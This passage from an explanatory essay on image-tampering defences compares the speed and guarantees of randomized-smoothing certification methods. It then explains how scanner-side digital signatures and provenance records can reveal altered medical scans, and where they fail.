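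Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 runs per ImageNet image, which took about 110 seconds on one graphics card. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 runs and a newer card, and needed about 14 seconds for each small photograph with ordinary smoothing and 23 with their own method. A hospital that reads 500 X-rays a day could accept a delay of 14 seconds per image, or even 110 if it spread the work over a few cards, but either delay would be too long for a driverless car.

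Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict how the vote among noisy copies would turn out, so that the service runs only this network, once per image. The certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of the usual method with a fixed number of runs, and after about 100,000 images the method had saved as much computation as the training used. The guarantee is weaker, though, because Park and colleagues calibrate the network's errors on a sample of images, and their proof covers new images drawn at random from the same source. An image that an attacker has altered is not a random draw, and the attacker may have chosen it because the second network gets it wrong. A service that may receive altered images would need to run the full vote to be sure.

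*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to certify nearly ten times faster and with higher accuracy. On small photographs, using a different measure of distance, it reports 76.1% certified accuracy at a radius where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. The method assumes that the classifier is approximately linear around each image, which the original theorem doesn't require. A gain this large deserves the scrutiny Tramèr recommends for detectors, starting with whether the certificates still hold when the approximation is poor.

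Even a fast certificate with a large radius would not protect a hospital from a convincing fake tumour. Adding a tumour to a scan changes what the scan shows, so a classifier should change its answer. A classifier that ignored every change that large would also miss real tumours.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature can reveal an added tumour because it detects any change to the file. When a scanner takes a picture, it can sign a short fingerprint of the file, which in practice no other file will share. The radiologist's computer later recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the signed one. If one pixel has changed by one level, the check fails, even if the attacker knows how it works.

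If the scanner in the hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues had signed each scan, the signature check would have failed for every scan that the hidden device altered, however natural the result looked. It would have caught removed tumours as reliably as added ones, which the radiologists could not do even after a warning.

The signature has to come from the scanner. If the storage system signs scans as they arrive, it also signs any that were altered on the way, and the radiologist receives an altered scan with a valid signature. The same happens if an attacker who controls the scanner's software changes the scan before the scanner signs it.

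A valid signature shows that the file is the one the scanner signed, but not that the picture is of the right patient or that nobody interfered with what was in front of the lens. The dishonest dermatologist can still get a valid signature by photographing another patient's mole or sticking a patch on the camera. If somebody warmed the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport, a signature on its reading of 21.9°C would still have been valid. A scanner that signs its pictures of ballots signs them after the dishonest printer has added the noise. A company can also sign a model that contains an undetectable backdoor, and the signature proves only that nobody has changed the model since.

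Hospitals also have good reasons to compress a scan, crop it or adjust its contrast, but any of these changes breaks the original signature. A provenance record deals with this by adding a signed entry for each change, which names the program that made it and gives the fingerprints of the file before and after. A reviewer can then trace the scan back to the scanner. But every program that can add entries is a possible point of attack. An attacker who controls the program that adjusts the contrast can use it to remove a tumour and sign the result as a routine adjustment. The hospital can guard against this by keeping the signed original so that a radiologist can compare the two versions, which a detector of faint noise cannot do.

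The hospital must also decide what to do with scans that have no signature. Many will be harmless, such as those from an older machine or another clinic. If the hospital accepts them without question, an attacker can alter a scan and delete its signature. If it refuses them, some patients will have to wait for a new scan. It could instead accept them with a visible warning and require a signed scan before any decision that would be hard to reverse, such as surgery. But a scan from which an attacker has removed a tumour rarely leads to such a decision, so the hospital would also need to require a signed scan before relying on a reassuring result.
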